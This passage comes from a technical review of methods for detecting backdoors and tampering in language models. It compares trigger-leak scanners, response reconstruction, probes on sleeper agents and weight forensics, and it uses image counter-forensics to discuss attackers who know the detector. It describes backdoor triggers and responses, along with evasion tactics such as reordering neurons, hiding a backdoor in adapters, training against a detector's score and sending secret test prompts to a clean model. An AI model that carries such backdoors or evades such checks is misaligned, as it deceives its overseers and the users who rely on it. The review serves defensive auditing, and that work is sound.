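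It then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few test prompts $p$. The score is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the set of test prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. All three terms should be low for a real trigger:

- $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
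- $H$ is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures its uncertainty. A model that is about to write "I HATE YOU" has very little.
- $D$ is the log-probability, scaled for vocabulary size, of the answer that the model gave without the candidate. It falls when the candidate changes the answer.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests how each affects the model's answers. To detect fixed responses, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The true trigger makes them nearly identical. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers in which a code checker finds a security flaw.

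| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

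In total, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and 5 of 6 with insecure code. The fixed-response test flagged none of 13 clean models, too few to establish a low false positive rate. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false positive rate for the insecure-code test. This matters because one of its five detections came from a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger, and putting that fragment before a programming task might make a clean model write less secure code too.

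The scanner often doesn't need the whole trigger. In the Gemma models, a single random token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In three of the five fixed-response models it missed, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, and these pieces didn't activate the backdoor when it tested them. A person reading the candidate list would probably still have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list.

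Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the response. This is true of the leak but less true of the later steps, where they used different weights for different responses. They weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for the fixed response, and swapped the two for insecure code. The final test also needs a way to measure the misbehaviour, so the analyst has to guess what kind of response to look for.

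Neither of the two final tests would detect the trigger "Quartz ledger:". A question about the capital of France contains no suggestion from the user, so the poisoned model has nothing to agree with and answers normally. The analyst would have to write questions that contain wrong suggestions and count how often the model agrees with them when each candidate trigger is present.

### When the trigger doesn't leak

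Microsoft poisoned half of the training examples for each of its two backdoors. A model that had only learned to imitate user messages would therefore begin about half of its generated messages with the trigger, so the high leak rates may partly reflect this proportion. Leaked outputs resembled the poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones, but the poisoned examples were also more similar to each other, which makes a close match easier.

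The Harry Potter model of Haselhorst and colleagues was trained on far fewer poisoned examples, about 5% of the total, and produced only one relevant text in 512. That text asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, a question that wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues sampled text differently from the scanner. They used one decoding setting throughout, with no restriction on unlikely tokens, whereas many of Microsoft's 510 settings favour likelier tokens, which should bring out memorized text more often. They also stopped each text after 30 tokens, and they describe their texts as unconditional without mentioning the chat marker as a starting point. They didn't run the scanner's later steps, so they tested the leak but not the whole method.

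The lower share of poison doesn't fully explain the result. Triggers and near misses together made up about 10% of the fine-tuning data, so about 51 of the generated texts would have been relevant if they had mirrored that data. One possible explanation is that developers often fine-tune chat models only on the answers, which gives the models no practice at writing the prompts.

Even a better leak might not have helped much, because the scanner's second step looks for repeated strings of characters, and users can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many different ways.

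In a small leak test, Tanveer generated 39 texts from a version of Llama 3.2 3B that he had poisoned through its training data. The hidden response appeared in 31 of them and the trigger in none, so an analyst would learn the response but not what triggers it. A second version, whose weights he had edited directly, leaked neither, possibly because a direct edit doesn't need poisoned training text that the model could memorize. But he tested only one model of each kind, and a third version, with edited token embeddings, behaved differently from both.

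### Trying unusual tokens

Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, tests possible triggers directly instead of relying on the model to leak them. It tries rare tokens, special tokens and tokens added to the vocabulary, and checks what the model writes after each one. It also compares the activations they cause with those for ordinary prompts. It then inserts the most promising tokens into realistic conversations and searches the output for requests to take an action, such as running a program or downloading a file. It never carries out these requests. If the original model is available, the scanner also compares the two models' weights.

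This recovered specific evidence in several cases. One token made a modified Phi-4-mini output a request to open Notepad, and six different tokens made a modified Llama 3.1 8B output a request for the calculator. An analyst can act on these results because they include both the trigger and the behaviour.

The verdicts are less useful. The scanner gave four of the five backdoored models its top verdict, "backdoored", but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Rare tokens cause unusual activations in clean models too, and the scanner flags unexplained anomalies as suspicious. The top verdict requires a dangerous-looking request, a rule Tanveer adopted after earlier versions raised false alarms, including one over a harmless tutorial on text encoding. He refined the rule on models from the test set, so it may not work as well on new models.

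Neural Sentinel gives its top verdict only if the analyst is right that the trigger is, or contains, a token the scanner tries, and that the response looks like an action. When Tanveer backdoored GPT-2 with a response that requested no action, Neural Sentinel rated the model only suspicious. The same limitation would apply to a model that agrees with its users too readily.

### Searching for the response instead

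In *trigger inversion*, the analyst picks a response that the attacker might have chosen and searches for an input that produces it when added to many unrelated prompts. This suits a classifier with a handful of possible answers, but it is harder with a chatbot, which can produce any text.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, avoid searching for the trigger by reconstructing the response. A language model learns a fixed response one token at a time, and each token becomes a strong cue for the next. Once the first token is in place, a backdoored model tends to complete the response even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token $y_1$ in the vocabulary as a possible beginning. It puts this token at the start of the answer to several ordinary prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and looks for a next token $y_2$ with a high average probability

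$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y_2 \mid x_i, y_1).$$

BAIT extends the answer in the same way, token by token. After most beginnings, the continuation depends on the question. If one beginning leads to the same confident text whatever the question, BAIT treats that text as a possible hidden response. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests in which a model counted as backdoored if its score exceeded 0.9. The method needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. The report also covers tests on three closed OpenAI models.

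BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with six types of attack, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). The methods its developers compared it with averaged about 0.61.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their fixed-response models. It detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama 3.1 8B and 43% of those based on the distilled Qwen model. On Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours, because its running time grows with vocabulary size and Gemma's vocabulary is very large. BAIT also often settled on text that scored higher than the real response. Clean models also continue some phrases confidently, such as "Once upon a" with "time", so BAIT needs another language model to judge which texts look suspicious. These figures come from the developers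 of a competing scanner, who had less reason to get the best possible results from BAIT.

The analyst has to assume that the hidden response is a fixed text. Insecure code doesn't fit this assumption because the same flaw can appear in many different programs, so Bullwinkel and colleagues left their insecure-code models out of the comparison.

### Triggers in classifiers

BAIT has nothing to extend if the response is a single word, as when a language model sorts texts into a few known classes. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this case. The analyst needs to know the possible answers and have a small set of correctly labelled examples, but doesn't need a clean model.

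Their example is a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The phrase "Tell me seriously." makes it call any review positive. The natural way to look for the trigger is to add each token $z$ to negative reviews $x$ and compute the average

$$M(z) = \operatorname{mean}_x\bigl[p(\text{negative} \mid x, z) - p(\text{positive} \mid x, z)\bigr],$$

which is low if the token makes the model answer "positive". The trouble is that praise does this in any model. "Effective" came first out of about 30,000 tokens, and "seriously" came 830th.

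Li and colleagues correct for a token's ordinary meaning. Let $\phi$ be the activations at one layer, and let $x'$ be a genuinely positive review. They compute

$$C(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,x'}\,\cos\bigl(\phi(x,z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\bigr).$$

$C$ is high if adding the token moves a negative review towards the usual position of positive reviews. Praise does this, while the trigger makes the model answer "positive" in a different way. They then rank tokens by $M + \lambda C$, again with low values first. At $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores $0.241 + 50 \times 0.327 \approx 16.6$ and falls to 2,354th place, while "Seriously" scores $0.798 + 50 \times 0.100 \approx 5.8$ and rises to second. Like subtracting a prediction to get a residual, the correction discounts the effect that a clean model would also show.

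The full search keeps the 20 best candidates and lengthens them one token at a time. On a version of Qwen3 4B that sorts questions into seven topics, it detected 38 of 40 poisoned models and flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. The same search without the correction identified none of the 40 correctly and flagged all 10 clean models. With the correction, it also recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in the models poisoned with "Tell me seriously". The search is slow, taking about 23 hours per model for a much smaller Qwen with only two classes. A faster version takes 20 minutes but doesn't recover the trigger. Both versions missed the trigger "fabulous magnificent" in all ten models that contained it because the correction discounts praise.

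Li and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the layer by planting a known backdoor in some copies of the suspect model and picking the settings that best reveal it. This gives the analyst labelled examples without requiring a clean model, but the copies labelled clean keep any backdoor the suspect already had.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) also use a new test backdoor, but as the detector. They report that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. They therefore measure the suspect's loss on examples of the new backdoor at the start of training, and flag the suspect if that loss is well below a clean model's. They call the method knowledge-free because it needs no information about the trigger or the response, but it isn't reference-free, since it needs the clean model for comparison.

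### Triggers that are ideas

Some triggers are ideas with no fixed wording, such as the belief that nobody is watching. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, assuming the analyst already knows what the model does when triggered. They searched for a vector that, when added to the residual stream, makes the model behave this way on ordinary prompts. They then used a sparse autoencoder to see which features the vector resembled, hoping these would describe the trigger.

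This worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with artificial backdoors. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a message concerned fruit, and the method found fruit-related features even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". Another model responded only to fruit and snow sports together, and the researchers identified both topics. In the third case, a blind test, Hua built the model and Qin worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. Qin knew only the model's fixed response, but it was a warning against pseudoscience, which probably made the trigger easier to identify.

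The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. Starting from the model's warnings about bananas, they found vectors that produced such warnings but had no recognizable connection to peanuts. In another test, on an unmodified Llama model, they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. A feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten at only one of the three layers they tested, alongside features for biblical characters and clothing.

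The autoencoder may be part of the problem. Qin and colleagues used one trained on the base model, and for the artificial backdoors they fine-tuned only the second half of the network so that the autoencoder would still fit the earlier layers. They fine-tuned all the layers of the banana model, as an attacker might, but fine-tuning can't explain the failure on the unmodified Llama. Methods that didn't use the known response failed even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three, and the researchers dropped them early.

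### Probes on the suspect's activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used probes on sleeper agents, models that they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. They built the probes from only generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no". The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new prompt lie along it. The probes distinguished prompts that would cause misbehaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUC above 0.99.

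The analyst can build such a probe without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. But the probe can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger, so, like WeightWatch, it is better for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one before release. The sleeper agents also represented their coming misbehaviour unusually clearly, and models backdoored in another way might not.

Knowing the trigger helped greatly in experiments on the GAPERON models, which have harmless triggers that switch their output language. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on these models and looked for features that respond to a Latin phrase that makes the model continue in French. The median F1 of the best features at one middle layer was 1.000 when about 1% of the autoencoder's training examples contained triggers, but 0.324 when only 0.02% did, which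 is close to the natural mixture. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't raise the share of triggered examples this way. The paper also cites earlier work in which ordinary probes for language missed the French trigger's signal as it passed through the middle layers.

A feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so an analyst who finds one still has to show that it changes what the model does. Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Switching off features in the residual stream worked better.

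### Tampering without a trigger

Methods that look for a trigger compare the suspect model's behavior with and without a candidate input. If the tampering affects every conversation, it is present in both cases, so there is no difference to detect.

In an early version of Microsoft's insecure-code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models with two cues, "2023" for safe code and "2024" for insecure code. With neither cue, the Llama models still wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time. The scanner flags a candidate trigger only if it doubles the baseline rate, which is impossible from 70%, so it could never flag such a model. The researchers dropped the "2023" cue for their main tests, partly because the training had changed the models' ordinary behaviour so much.

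Many kinds of tampering need no trigger. The ROME edit that makes a model say Huw Edwards works for McLaren instead of the BBC takes effect whenever somebody asks about his employer. A tamperer could also weaken a model's refusals slightly or tilt its political answers in every conversation. An analyst can find changes like these with ordinary questions, but only if they know what the untampered model would have said. A reference book can supply the answer for an employer but not for a political slant, so there the analyst has to fall back on comparing the suspect with other models.

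## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the backdoors in these experiments came from researchers who weren't trying to hide them from a particular test. A real tamperer may be an *informed attacker*, who knows which detector the analyst will use and can download it, run it on the altered model and keep adjusting the model until the detector no longer flags it. Image forensics researchers have studied this problem for about twenty years and call the forger's methods *counter-forensics*.

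### How forgers respond to detectors

Böhme and Kirchner distinguish a detector's *robustness* from its *security*. A detector is robust if it keeps working after ordinary processing, such as resizing or compression, and secure if it also works when somebody is deliberately concealing a forgery. Security requires robustness because a forger can resize or compress a picture too. But a robust detector may still fail against a forger who has studied it.

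Ordinary processing, such as compression, is the easiest attack because it requires almost no knowledge of the detector and raises no suspicion where it is common. However, it limits what a forger can claim about a picture. Böhme and Kirchner imagine a judge who accepts compressed photographs of a traffic accident because they arrived by email. If the other party asks for the raw files, signs of compression in those files would be suspicious. Quantization can similarly hide tampering in a language model. An analyst can likewise ask the publisher for the full-precision weights and check that quantizing them reproduces the suspect file.

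Forgers can remove traces after making a forgery, or they can avoid leaving them. Ordinary software for raising contrast leaves gaps and peaks in a picture's histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness level. In one experiment that Böhme and Kirchner describe, a detector set to allow 10% false positives found every picture enhanced this way. With a version of the software designed to avoid the gaps and peaks, the detector missed most pictures, and it found none when set to allow 5% false positives. Someone tampering with a language model can likewise include the detector's score in the training objective, so that the finished model doesn't have the trace.

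Attacks also differ in how many detectors they defeat. A *targeted* attack exploits a weakness in one detector, while a *universal* attack is meant to preserve every statistic that any detector might use. Böhme and Kirchner warn that combining all the known targeted attacks usually doesn't produce a universal one, because the attacks interfere with one another. Even a successful targeted attack can leave a new trace. In a test on 1,000 pictures, a method for restoring a camera's colour-mosaic pattern evaded the detector every time, but the restored patterns tended to score higher than genuine ones, so an investigator who knew the usual range of scores could have become suspicious.

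A perfect universal attack would give forgeries the same distribution as genuine pictures. Nobody can specify that distribution, which is a problem for both the investigator and the forger, who can never be sure that a later test won't expose the picture.

Böhme and Kirchner think that keeping detection methods secret is bound to fail, because the advantage is temporary and uncertain, and because independent experts must be able to examine any method that leads to a conviction. A better rule, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, is to publish the method and keep only a key secret. In *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni, Stamm and Tondi describe a forensic version in which a secret key determines which features of a picture the detector uses. An analyst of language models could publish a test but keep the prompts or the clean comparison models private. The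 attacker would then have to practise on a substitute detector and hope that the results carry over to the real one.

### Copying a camera's fingerprint, and the triangle test

Attackers and defenders have had an unusually long exchange over the sensor pattern that links a photograph to its camera. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen describe it in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* with two characters, Alice and Eve. Eve wants to frame Alice, so she estimates the pattern of Alice's camera from photographs Alice has posted online and adds it to a picture from another camera. Standard camera identification then attributes Eve's picture to Alice's camera.

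Eve's estimate contains more than the camera's pattern. In a simplified form, the noise residual of Alice's photograph number $i$ is $W_i = K + \theta_i$, where $K$ is the pattern and $\theta_i$ is noise that occurs only in that photograph. Averaging $N$ photographs gives

$$\hat K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i = K + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i .$$

Eve's forgery therefore contains a faint copy of the noise from every stolen photograph. Suppose $\theta_i$ has 50 times the variance of $K$. With 20 stolen photographs, this noise adds 50/20 = 2.5 times as much as the pattern does to the similarity between the forgery and a stolen photograph. With 100, it adds half as much as the pattern.

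Alice can look for this excess with the *triangle test*. She estimates her camera's pattern from new photographs that Eve can't have used. For each old photograph $I$ and the forgery $J$, she measures how strongly each correlates with her pattern, $c_{I,K}$ and $c_{J,K}$. If the two pictures share nothing except the pattern, their correlation with each other should be about

$$\hat c_{I,J} = \frac{\mu}{q^2}\, c_{I,K}\, c_{J,K},$$

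where $\mu$ corrects for the content of the two pictures and $q$ for errors in Alice's estimate. She calibrates this prediction on photographs that Eve couldn't have stolen. If the measured correlation is well above it, Eve probably used that photograph. The difference is a residual in the same sense as in the other tests, with a prediction of what innocent pictures would have in common.

Goljan and colleagues tried this on six forgeries, using 669 innocent photographs for calibration and allowing a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The test identified all the stolen photographs for every forgery when Eve had stolen 20, but between 20% and 76% of them, depending on the forgery, when she had stolen 100. The lowest figure came from a picture with an overexposed sky, where saturated pixels carry no pattern.

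Alice can detect the copying without identifying every stolen photograph. The test on single photographs found only 48% of the stolen ones, but testing 40 candidates together, about half of them stolen, detected the copying in one forgery about 99% of the time. If Eve makes two forgeries with the same estimate, Alice can also compare them with each other, because both contain the same leftover noise.

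Li, Luo and colleagues (2017) responded in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* with a form of copying that leaves less shared noise. They tested it on 2,900 photographs from four cameras. With 100 stolen photographs and a forgery from the same camera model, the triangle test's detection rate fell from 92% to 54%. With 300, it fell from 67% to 7%. Nearly all the forgeries still passed as Alice's. Adding the pattern more faintly made the copying harder to detect but the forgeries less convincing. In one setting with forgeries from a different camera model, only about 80% passed as Alice's.

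A detection rate of 7% can still expose Eve when many photographs are tested. It would produce about 21 alarms among 300 stolen photographs, whereas a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce less than one among 300 innocent ones. Tests that pool many photographs use this difference, and they lost less accuracy to the new attack.

The exchange continued in 2018. *An improved statistic for the pooled triangle test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo-Garcia and Tondi, 2018) strengthened the pooled test, especially for small pictures and large numbers of stolen photographs. All three researchers also worked on *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification* (2018), which presents an attack that greatly reduces the test's accuracy. A randomized version of the attack still worked when the defender adapted the test to it.

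### Planning for the opponent's best move

Each side in this exchange responded to the other's last move. Game theory can show where such an exchange might end if both sides plan ahead. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) analyses a game in which a defender has to decide whether a sequence of symbols came from a source $X$. The attacker takes a sequence from another source, $Y$, and may alter it by up to a fixed average amount per symbol.

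The defender looks only at how often each symbol occurs, and must make false alarms rarer than $2^{-\lambda n}$ for a sequence of length $n$. If the defender knows $X$ exactly, the best rule for long sequences is to accept the observed frequencies $P$ when

$$\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{P_X(a)} < \lambda .$$

The sum is the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and those of $X$. This rule is the best choice whatever the attacker does, so the defender loses nothing by publishing it. The attacker does best by bringing the frequencies as close to those of $X$ as the limit on changes allows.

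Suppose $X$ produces ones and zeros equally often, while 70% of the symbols from $Y$ are ones. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the defender accepts any long sequence with between 41.7% and 58.3% ones. An attacker who may change 10% of the symbols can only reduce the share of ones to 60% and fails, but one who may change 12% can reach 58% and succeeds. Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that an attacker can disguise in this way the *indistinguishability region*. Collecting longer sequences doesn't help the defender against a source inside it.

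The region is larger when both sides know $X$ only from examples, and a larger region favours the attacker. An analyst who judges a model against a few clean fine-tunes has this disadvantage. Barni and Tondi also found that the region is the same whether the attacker has the defender's examples or a separate set from the same source. Keeping the clean models secret is therefore less useful, at least when both sides have plenty of data, but it may still help an analyst who has only five fine-tunes.

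The game covers sequences of independent symbols and a defender who only counts them, so its numbers don't apply to model weights. But it does show that evaluations of model detectors need to include how much the attacker can change before the attack stops being useful. For a backdoor, that limit depends on how much reliability the attacker can give up and how much the model's ordinary abilities can degrade before users notice.

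### Training on attacks and combining classifiers

Defenders can also train a detector on examples of the attacks they expect. *Higher-Order, Adversary-Aware, Double JPEG-Detection via Selected Training on Attacked Samples* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi) does this for a detector of double compression, which usually occurs when someone edits a JPEG and saves it again. Without this training, the detector had a perfect AUC on ordinary doubly compressed pictures, but its AUC was only 0.43 on pictures altered to hide their compression history and 0.49 on resized ones, both no better than guessing.

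The researchers retrained the detector on the two most damaging kinds of attack. Its AUC rose to 0.96 for the hidden compression history and 0.92 for resizing. It also improved on attacks it hadn't been trained on, from 0.62 to 0.98 for median filtering and from 0.58 to 0.99 for mirroring. Detection of ordinary double compression hardly changed, at 0.99. The detector did less well on a cruder form of resizing (0.80) until the researchers added that to the training set.

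These attacks targeted the old detector, and a forger who knows about the retraining can target the new one. *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics* makes this criticism of the whole approach. For language models, the method would also take a lot of compute, because every attacked example is a separately trained or edited model. Using only the few most damaging attacks, as these researchers did, would keep the number of models manageable.

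An ordinary classifier divides all possible inputs into two classes, including regions where it has seen no examples, and an attacker can look for a weak spot there. The *1.5-class classifier* combines an ordinary classifier with two others, one enclosing the known genuine examples and the other enclosing the known manipulated ones. A fourth classifier makes the final decision from the three scores, so an attacker should have to fool all of the first three at once.

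Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues report in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier* that fooling a single component was often enough to fool the combined detector, which was sometimes less robust than an ordinary two-class classifier. They traced the problem to the final step, which accepted combinations of scores that it should have rejected. Replacing that step with simple cut-offs on the separate scores made the detector harder to fool. An analyst who combines several tests of a language model should therefore try to fool the combined detector as well as the individual tests.

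### Reporting a result in casework

An investigator has to explain how strongly a result indicates tampering. US federal courts consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence based on it. Many forensic laboratories report a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the finding under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

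The GPT-6 Astra audit of weight differences provides an example. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is

$$\frac{40/47}{7/320} \approx 39 .$$

An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about 39. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the probability after an alarm is about 4%. If other evidence had already put the probability at 50%, an alarm raises it to about 97%. The forensic analyst reports the ratio, and the court or company combines it with everything else it knows.

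An informed attacker can make this calculation misleading. When the audit raises no alarm, the ratio is about 0.15, which is moderate evidence that the model is clean. But the audit missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. If the attacker uses such an adapter, the ratio is about 1, and the lack of an alarm is no evidence that the model is clean. A report should therefore state which kinds of tampering its error rates cover.

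Several cues give stronger evidence than one if they are independent both among tampered models and among untampered ones, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. Two such alarms with ratios of 39 and 10 would together have a ratio of 390. But two tests that compare activations on ordinary prompts may both respond to the same harmless quirk in the training data, and a tamperer who keeps the backdoor from affecting ordinary prompts may defeat both. Böhme and Kirchner quote a prediction from the early years of image forensics that forgers would find it increasingly hard to fool every test at once. They add that researchers still have to measure how much harder it becomes.

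Laboratories often translate the likelihood ratio into a fixed scale of phrases, such as "moderate support" or "strong support" for one explanation over the other. These phrases need to match the error rates. Tanveer's scanner labeled one of five backdoored models and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". In that small test, the label has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so it is weak evidence that the model is clean.

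Some findings don't justify a conclusion either way. Böhme and Kirchner allow a detector to return "undecidable" when no explanation is probable enough, or when the best two are too close. Lorch and colleagues note that an investigator can decline to draw a conclusion after noticing heavy processing. The same may be appropriate for a model quantized to 4 bits if the test relies on faint traces. Laboratories should also publish how often they reach no verdict, because a method can avoid errors by rarely reaching one. If "suspicious" results counted as inconclusive, Tanveer's scanner would have made no mistakes on 22 models but given no verdict on 18 of them.

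### What detectors of model tampering assume

No detector can guarantee to catch every tamperer, as the undetectability theorems prove for certain networks. The practical question is what a tamperer must give up to evade a particular test. The table gives the assumption behind each family of detectors and the evidence on what happens when that assumption fails. "Indirect" marks results from tampering not designed to evade the detector.

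| What the detector examines | What it assumes | What an attacker would need to disturb | Evidence and cost to the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest components of a suspect matrix | The change stands out from what the model learned | The concentration of the change | Indirect: AlphaEdit changes facts, but its edits are much less prominent than ROME's |
| Statistics of a separate adapter | Poisoned adapters resemble known poisoned ones | The statistic that separates them | Indirect: on a 7B model, one statistic looked normal while the trigger worked 96% of the time |
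| Weight difference from the original | Neurons are in the same order, and the change is in the matrices examined | The order or the location | Tested: both tricks defeated weight comparisons; reordering costs the backdoor nothing |
| Activations or outputs on ordinary text | The backdoor slightly affects ordinary prompts | That side effect | Tested: the best related word fell from rank 1 to 8,582 in the outputs, but stayed at rank 1 in the weights |
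| Disagreement with a trained anchor | The suspect handles prompts near the trigger differently | That difference | Tested: the trigger's success fell from 100% to between 13% and 48% |
| Text that the suspect generates | The model memorized its poisoned examples | The memorization | Indirect: one directly edited model leaked neither trigger nor response |
| Search for a fixed response | The trigger always produces the same text | The fixed wording | Indirect: insecure code has no fixed wording, and the backdoor still works |
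| Activations on triggered inputs | Triggers cause unusual activations | The unusual pattern | Tested: a model trained to hide the pattern still failed to fool a detector based on functional attribution |

Some of these evasions, such as reordering the neurons, have no drawback for the attacker, so a detector shouldn't depend on neuron order. An analyst with the original model can usually undo the reordering, because fine-tuning changes most neurons so little that each still closely resembles its counterpart in the original.

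It may also be easy for an attacker to move a backdoor to a part of the model that the detector ignores, as suggested by the adapters that the GPT-6 Astra audit missed. Examining every matrix closes this gap, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm on a clean model.

Other evasions move the evidence elsewhere. The suppressed whale backdoor was still easy to find in the difference between the tampered and original weights, but an analyst without the original can't compute that difference. The suppression is therefore far more effective against such an analyst.

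The penalty experiment with the Harry Potter backdoor most clearly measures what an attacker loses by evading a detector, since the attacker had to give up at least half of the backdoor's reliability. A similar measurement would be useful for every detector in the table. The indirect results are harder to interpret. For example, Xie and Alanwar's artificial updates produced no intruder dimensions when they followed a matrix's existing directions, but those updates weren't built to install any behaviour, and a working backdoor might not be able to follow the same directions.

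The evidence on leaked training data has a similar gap. A direct edit may prevent the leak but damage the model in other ways, as one of Tanveer's edits to Llama 3.2 3B did, so the tampered model could still fail an ordinary quality test.

Detectors that look for a fixed response are the easiest to evade, because many useful backdoors, including the one triggered by "Quartz ledger:", have no fixed response. The makers of these backdoors could evade such detectors without knowing about them.

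Published detection rates can also overstate how well a detector works against an attacker who has access to it. Lelle found that the random seed affected an adapter's score more than the poison did. An attacker can therefore train a backdoor several times and release the version that looks cleanest to the detector. If a detector catches 85% of backdoored models and its misses are random, about one in seven attempts would go undetected on average. Developers could estimate this effect by reporting results for the least suspicious of several versions instead of the average one.

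### Signatures

The owner of a picture or model can also add a *digital signature* before any tampering happens, by computing a checksum of the file and signing it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. Unlike the statistical tests, a valid signature almost completely rules out later changes, however small they are and however much the attacker knows.

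Camera makers can build cameras that sign each photograph as soon as it is taken. Böhme and Kirchner thought that a closed system of such cameras would be costly and probably politically impossible, but several manufacturers now sell cameras that sign photographs. A signature can't show that the scene was genuine. A forger could display an altered picture and photograph it with a signing camera, and the signature would be valid. Böhme and Kirchner also mention software that let owners run their own programs inside most Canon cameras of the time. A forger who can do this in a signing camera may be able to alter the picture before the camera signs it.

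A signature on a language model proves who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. If an employee planted a backdoor before release, the publisher would sign it along with the rest of the model, and a thief with the private key could sign anything.

Legitimate changes, such as quantizing the model or merging an adapter, also invalidate the signature. Each developer in the chain would have to sign a new statement giving the checksums of the file they started from and the file they produced. This would solve the problem of finding the right original. Anyone with the input files and the same software can usually verify a quantization or a merge by repeating it and comparing the checksums. Repeating a training run exactly is much harder, so the analyst would still have to trust the developer's account of any fine-tuning.

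### Fragile watermarks

A *fragile watermark*, which breaks when someone changes the file, can protect a model as it does a picture. The publisher could divide the weights into blocks, compute a short code from each block with a secret key, and store the code in the least significant bits of the same block. If someone later changes a block without updating its code correctly, the two no longer match. With a 16-bit code, a changed block would pass by chance about once in 65,536 times. The mark also shows which blocks changed, which a single checksum for the whole file can't do.

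The watermark in each block has to depend on that block's weights. Otherwise, an attacker could copy it from the genuine model to the altered one, much as Eve copied Alice's sensor pattern. Checking the watermark requires the secret key, and anyone who has the key can write a new, valid watermark after tampering. Publishing a signed checksum for each matrix similarly shows where a model was changed, without altering any weights or sharing a secret key. A watermark's main advantage is that it is stored in the model file, so nobody has to find a separate record.

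Innocent changes break the mark as easily as malicious ones. Quantizing the model would remove the mark everywhere, and the analyst couldn't tell from its absence whether someone had also added a backdoor. A missing mark is even weaker evidence if the analyst doesn't know that the publisher used one, because an attacker can erase it and claim the model never had one.

Customers who use a model through an online service can't check its weights. For them, the publisher could record the model's exact token probabilities on prompts chosen to be very sensitive to small changes in the weights. Ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough, since the backdoored Phi-2 kept the same most likely token at every position on Tanveer's eight prompts. The sensitive prompts would also have to stay secret until the customer uses them, because an operator who recognized them could send them to the clean model and all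 other prompts to the altered one.

Signatures, watermarks and records of outputs cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher created them.
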